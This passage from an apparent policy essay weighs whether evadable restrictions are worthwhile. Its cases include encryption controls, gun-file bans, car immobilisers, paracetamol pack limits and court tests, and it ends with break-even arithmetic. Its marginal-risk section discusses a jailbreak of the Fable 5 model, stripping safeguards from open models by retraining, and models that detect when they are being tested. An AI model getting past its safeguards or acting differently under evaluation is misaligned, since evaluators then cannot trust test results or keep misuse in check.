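| Encryption export limits | Very easy | American software companies | Hundreds of foreign products | Probably many users of ordinary American software | Anyone who looked for a stronger product | Weak browsers, later attacks; lost sales of unknown size | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
| Clipper chip | Chip hard, rival software easy | Chip factory | Other encryption products | No data | Anyone using another product | Small, because few people bought it | Abandoned |
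| Britain's notices to Apple | Encryption software easy | Apple | Other storage; encrypting files first | No data | No data; probably careful offenders | Loss of an optional security setting | Hearing due in 2027 |
| Apple's photo scanning | Images very easy | iPhones using iCloud Photos | Turning iCloud Photos off | Nobody; never launched | Not applicable | None; never launched | Abandoned in 2022 |
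| EU message scanning | Images very easy | A few large services | Encrypted apps, dark-web forums | Some careless offenders; number unknown | Users of services that do not scan | Searches of private messages, false alarms | Voluntary until April 2028; permanent law undecided |
| Bans on gun files | Very easy | Weak: known websites only | Copies on foreign sites | No data | Anyone using those copies | Hobbyists and designers lose access | In force; appeal pending |
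| Rules on gun kits | Hard | Kit sellers | Printed, stolen or illegally bought guns | Probably some kit buyers | Owners of older kits, people with printers | Background checks, serial numbers | In force |
| Printer-blocking laws | Designs easy to copy and alter | Printer makers | Older or home-built printers | Too new | Too new | Too new | Waiting for proof that blocking works |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | Hard while weights stay private | Anthropic | Weaker models | No data | No data | Every customer lost access | Withdrawn after 18 days |
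| AI chip controls | Very hard | A few manufacturers | Smuggled chips, rented computers | Disputed | Some smugglers | Licences and delays | In force |

The column on who was stopped has the least evidence. Someone who gives up on printing a gun leaves no record, but anyone can find a foreign website that still offers the file. This makes restrictions look less effective than they are. But governments could have published some of the missing evidence, such as how many investigations Apple's security setting had obstructed, and they would have had reason to if it supported their rules.

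Kits and chips have the strongest chokepoints, because somebody has to make and ship every one. The other restrictions depend on a company remaining the most convenient supplier of something that people can copy or replace. These ten cases are not a fair sample of all restrictions, because they are well known for having been fought over. A restriction that works without dispute, such as the banknote check in colour copiers, attracts much less attention.

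### Why determined actors get through

A determined person can get around a restriction in four main ways. They can copy the restricted item, as people did with PGP and the Liberator files, or find a substitute, such as a foreign encryption product. They can also use a supplier in a place where the rule does not apply, or build a private tool, as al-Qaeda's supporters did with their encryption program. A government would have to block all four to stop such a person, and most of these rules blocked only one.

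A restriction that determined people can avoid can still hinder them if the substitutes are worse or easier to watch. Criminals who paid for EncroChat phones escaped the limits of ordinary apps, but they gathered on one service that the police could attack without affecting anyone else's messages. Similarly, an attacker who uses a weaker AI model may fail more often.

Opportunistic actors often don't look for a substitute, as Facebook's reports from open scanning suggest. Some act on impulse and lose interest if they have to wait. Others lack the skill to build a printer or alter a design.

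The difference between the two groups can disappear when one skilled person, such as a gun dealer or someone who publishes altered designs, does the work for everyone else. Restrictions on software and files are especially vulnerable to this, because using a workaround takes almost none of the skill needed to create it.

### Evidence that avoidable obstacles can work

Criminologists have studied similar problems under the name of situational crime prevention, which means making a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding in a particular setting, for example with better locks or street lighting. The usual objection is that offenders move to another place, target or method, which criminologists call displacement.

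Displacement is less common than the objection implies. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations that had looked for displacement, with 574 observations in total. It found signs of displacement in 26% of the observations and signs of the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the protected area or target, in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police, advises treating these numbers as a general guide, because the reviewers recorded anything "consistent with" either effect. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), a review of measures covering larger areas, found no significant overall evidence of either.

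One of the best individual studies is about car theft. From October 1998 the EU required every new car to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. Thieves could still steal the key, tow the car away or choose an older car. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch records of 24 car models from 1995 to 2008 to measure how thieves responded.

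Manufacturers made the immobiliser standard in different models in different years, so the researchers could compare cars with and without it while allowing for the model, the car's age, the year it was made and the year of the theft. A simple comparison of new and old cars would have been misleading, because thieves may prefer cars of a certain age and new cars have other security features.

The working paper's results imply that a car with the device was about half as likely to be stolen as one without it. Theft of older cars without the device rose by about 30%, although that estimate is imprecise, and the net fall in theft was about 37%. The paper itself gives these changes as 72%, 26% and 46%, which are wrong because the researchers read them directly from a logarithmic scale. *The engine immobiliser*, the version published in 2016, gives a net fall of 40%.

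The obstacle also worked best against opportunistic thieves. On the same corrected scale, theft of the two cheapest classes of car, which joyriders often took, fell by about half. In the most expensive class, which attracted more professional thieves, the estimated fall was about 15%, too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals took about ten years to learn to reprogram the car's electronics. Some theft was displaced, but this did not cancel the benefit.

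Britain's limit on paracetamol pack sizes was easier to avoid, and the evidence for its effect is weaker. The government introduced it in September 1998, partly because many overdoses were impulsive and used medicine already at home. Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *Studies to evaluate the impact of the 1998 UK legislation*, compared deaths in England and Wales over the next 11 years with a projection of the earlier trend. They found 765 fewer deaths by suicide or of undetermined intent than expected, a fall of 43%. When they assumed that deaths would not have risen without the law, the fall was 36%.

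Deaths from other drugs also fell over the period, by 25%, but without a sudden drop when the law took effect. But the sudden drop in paracetamol deaths disappeared when the researchers moved the starting date back nine months, to when manufacturers began changing the packs. They also could not measure how many people had switched to another method, although suicides declined overall.

An earlier study, *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007), compared paracetamol deaths with trends in other kinds of poisoning. According to *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007), average deaths had fallen from 212 a year to 154, but the earlier study found little evidence that the rule was the cause. The longer study strengthens the case for the rule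 but does not settle it.

These results make it hard to dismiss a restriction just because people can avoid it, but they apply only partly to software. A car thief has to find another car for every theft, while someone who has found a foreign copy of a gun file can keep it. Obstacles should work better when users face them every time, as with an AI service that checks each request, than when users only have to download a file once.

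### Proportionality in European courts

Even a restriction that works may be unlawful. When a measure interferes with a right, European courts ask whether it is proportionate. The measure must usually be suitable, meaning that it can help achieve a legitimate aim, and necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well. The court then weighs the benefit against the harm to people's rights. The European Court of Human Rights words its test differently, requiring an interference to have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society".

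The most relevant judgment on encryption is the European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In July 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide whatever the agency needed to decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram said it could not comply without weakening the encryption for everyone, because all six had turned on "secret chats", which use end-to-end encryption. Russian courts fined Telegram and ordered the blocking of the app. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the order with 34 other people, but Russian courts held that it did not affect their rights.

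The Strasbourg judges disagreed. They accepted that Russia had legitimate aims, including preventing terrorism, and that encryption can complicate investigations. But complying would apparently have required Telegram to weaken encryption for all its users, including people who posed no threat. Criminals could also exploit the weakness. The judges noted that there were other ways to investigate, and concluded that the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate. They also condemned the requirement to store everyone's messages for six months and the FSB's direct access to them. (Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, but the court could still rule on earlier events.)

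EDRi's *European Court of Human Rights confirms* describes the ruling as a direct challenge to European plans to weaken encryption. That description is fair for plans that would weaken it for everyone, but the judges relied on technical evidence that the Russian government did not try to rebut. Another government could try to show that its method affected only suspects. Supporters of client-side scanning could also argue that it leaves encryption intact, though they would still have to answer the court's objection to indiscriminate surveillance.

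Britain is bound by the same convention, so Apple can use the judgment in its case against the government. The notice is probably suitable, because investigators used iCloud data before Apple offered Advanced Data Protection. Necessity is harder to show, because police can search or hack a suspect's phone and the government has not published evidence that these methods are not enough.

The balance is less clear than in Telegram's case. Telegram would have had to break a protection that people were using, whereas Apple can apparently comply by withdrawing one, and its standard encryption remains. A court might consider that a smaller interference, but customers who chose the setting to protect themselves from hackers would still lose that protection. The government has not shown, on the public evidence, that the notice is necessary, although the tribunal will also hear evidence in private.

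### Levels of scrutiny in American speech law

American courts do not apply one proportionality test to every restriction on speech. They first choose how closely to examine the law, and that choice often decides the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains the three levels:

- Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Courts usually apply this test to laws that restrict speech because of its content.
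- Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show an important interest and a law that is not substantially broader than necessary.
- Under rational-basis review, the law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate interest.

Two Supreme Court cases about online pornography show how much the level of scrutiny matters. In 2004 the Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law meant to keep sexual material online away from children, and held that the law was probably unconstitutional because filtering software could do the job with less burden on adults. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six justices applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and upheld it. Opponents again proposed filtering software and pointed out that children could find similar material elsewhere. The majority replied that intermediate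 scrutiny does not require the least restrictive method or a law without gaps.

The majority reasoned that Texas was regulating children's access to material they had no right to see, and that the law burdened adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the law regulated adults' speech directly, because adults had to identify themselves to websites that hackers might attack. She would have applied strict scrutiny, though she thought the law might have passed it.

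New Jersey's ban on distributing gun files has not yet faced any of these tests. The Third Circuit, in an opinion by Krause, upheld the dismissal of the challenge because Defense Distributed had not shown that the First Amendment covered its files. If a better-prepared plaintiff did, the state would have great difficulty defending the ban under strict scrutiny, because it would have to explain why it could not instead prosecute unlicensed people for printing guns, already a crime under the same statute.

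Under intermediate scrutiny, New Jersey could argue that it was regulating gun-making and burdened engineers' discussions only incidentally. The copies on foreign websites would not necessarily defeat the law, because a law does not have to close every gap. The state would still have to show that the ban helped reduce untraceable guns without restricting much more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, the ban would almost certainly survive.

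It is uncertain which test a court would choose. The Congressional Research Service notes that after *Paxton* two federal appeals courts, ruling on the same day, applied different levels of scrutiny to laws that mainly regulated conduct. A ruling also would not show whether the ban works, since a court can uphold a law that most determined people get around, or strike down an effective one because a narrower law would have worked as well.

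### Marginal risk

Policymakers and researchers who work on AI often ask instead how much more harm people can do with a tool than with existing ones. They call this added harm the tool's marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a method for assessing it in open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps, which also work for a closed model such as Fable 5.

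| Step | Applied to the order of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A foreign user gets past Fable 5's safeguards and uses it to attack computers |
| Assess the risk without the model | Weaker models could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic |
| Assess existing defences | Software makers repair flaws; AI companies watch for misuse |
| Estimate the added risk | Small for the reported jailbreak, possibly large for a universal one |
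| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Anthropic could add a filter or close accounts, because the model ran on servers it controlled |
| State the uncertainty | Anthropic made the comparison, and the government has not published its evidence |

The result depends mainly on which threat officials had in mind. If they feared only the reported jailbreak, the order prevented little. A universal jailbreak would have exposed abilities that no weaker model offered, but officials would have needed evidence that one was likely to be found.

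The method can support a restriction as well as oppose one. In 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but considerable for making fake intimate images of real people. Better defences were available against the misuse of software flaws than against the fake images. Open models have since become so much better at hacking that the finding about software flaws needs to be reassessed.

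According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing alternatives. A comparison made at release can miss later dangers, because people may retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss danger that builds up over many small steps. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Each company can truthfully say that its release added little, even though the tenth model is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Regulators therefore need to track the total risk as well as each addition to it.

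### A break-even calculation

None of these tests specifies how much a restriction may cost, but the immobiliser study offers a simple way to work it out. The device cost about €50 per car, and manufacturers had to fit it to 34 cars to prevent one theft, so each prevented theft cost about €1,700. The average vehicle theft costs society about €6,600, according to one estimate that van Ours and Vollaard cite. The rule was therefore well worth its cost, even though most people who paid for the device would never have had their cars stolen.

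The same reasoning applies to a general-purpose tool. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million people use the tool and one in 10,000 misuses it each year, which makes 1,000 offenders. If a restriction deters 40% of them, and each would have caused $20,000 of harm, it prevents 400 cases and $8 million of harm a year. The restriction is worthwhile if it costs each lawful user 50 cents a year, or about $5 million in total. At $1 per user, the total is about $10 million, which is more than the harm prevented.

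The most that the restriction can cost each lawful user before it does more harm than good is approximately:

share who misuse the tool × share of those deterred × harm per case

In this example, that is 0.0001 × 0.4 × $20,000, or 80 cents. The number of users does not appear in the formula, because more users mean more offenders as well as more people bearing the cost. The limit falls in proportion to the share of users who are offenders, so if only one user in 100,000 were an offender, it would be 8 cents.

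For someone who values an hour at $30, eighty cents is equivalent to less than two minutes of inconvenience a year. A cheap check that nobody notices could stay below that limit, but a refused print job or a long wait for a licence would quickly exceed it. The calculation also has to include a dollar figure for lost privacy, which people value very differently. Those who believe that searching a private phone without suspicion is wrong in itself would reject the calculation.

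### When one act could cause most of the harm

The example assumes that harm is spread fairly evenly among offenders. If there were also a determined group with a 1% chance each year of using the tool in an attack that would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected harm from that group would be $100 million a year, five times the $20 million from all 1,000 ordinary offenders. A change of more than 0.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of an attack would then affect expected harm more than ending all ordinary misuse.

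| What the restriction does | Benefit a year | Cost a year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deters 40% of ordinary offenders only | $8 million | $5 million | $3 million gain |
| Also cuts the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.9% | $18 million | $5 million | $13 million gain |
| Deters ordinary offenders, but raises the chance of an attack to 1.03% | $8 million | $8 million | No gain |

One reading of this result favours restrictions, because even a brief delay is very valuable. Keeping the group from getting the tool for six months removes half a year of risk, worth $50 million, which would pay for the restriction for ten years. If defenders use those months to make repairs that halve the later risk, they save another $50 million every year afterwards.

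But the delay has to reduce the danger. If the group has already decided on an attack and just waits six months to carry it out, the damage is the same. A delay is most useful when defenders can use the tool in the meantime, or when attackers might lose interest or get caught.

The opposite reading is that a control that stops casual users but not determined groups does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. In the first row of the table, it removes $8 million of the $120 million in expected harm, about 7%, and none of the part that worries officials most. It may still be worth having for its effect on ordinary crime, but a government should then defend it on those grounds and not by citing the possible catastrophe.

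Such a rule can even make things worse. In the last row, the whole gain disappears if the yearly chance of an attack rises from 1% to 1.03%. A restriction could cause that rise by leaving a new weakness in everyone's software, or by taking a tool away from people who use it to repair flaws. Nobody could measure such a small change, so this kind of calculation cannot prove that a restriction is safe.

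Whether a restriction is justified when some people can evade it depends on the kind of harm and on whether the restriction reaches the people who could cause the worst of it. Many separate offenders share abuse images, so stopping the careless ones can do a lot of good even if the most careful escape. Gun crime is similar, although one attacker can kill many people. With AI models that might help someone attack a power grid, a few skilled groups could account for most of the danger. Chip controls have some chance of slowing such groups, but a ban based on customers' nationality has much less.

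The size of the feared disaster is not enough to justify a restriction. Officials could justify almost any restriction by raising the damage estimate from $10 billion to $100 billion, and they rarely have good evidence for either figure. They are more likely to have evidence about how an attacker would get the tool and which steps the restriction would block. If it would block none of them, it has no benefit, however large the potential damage.
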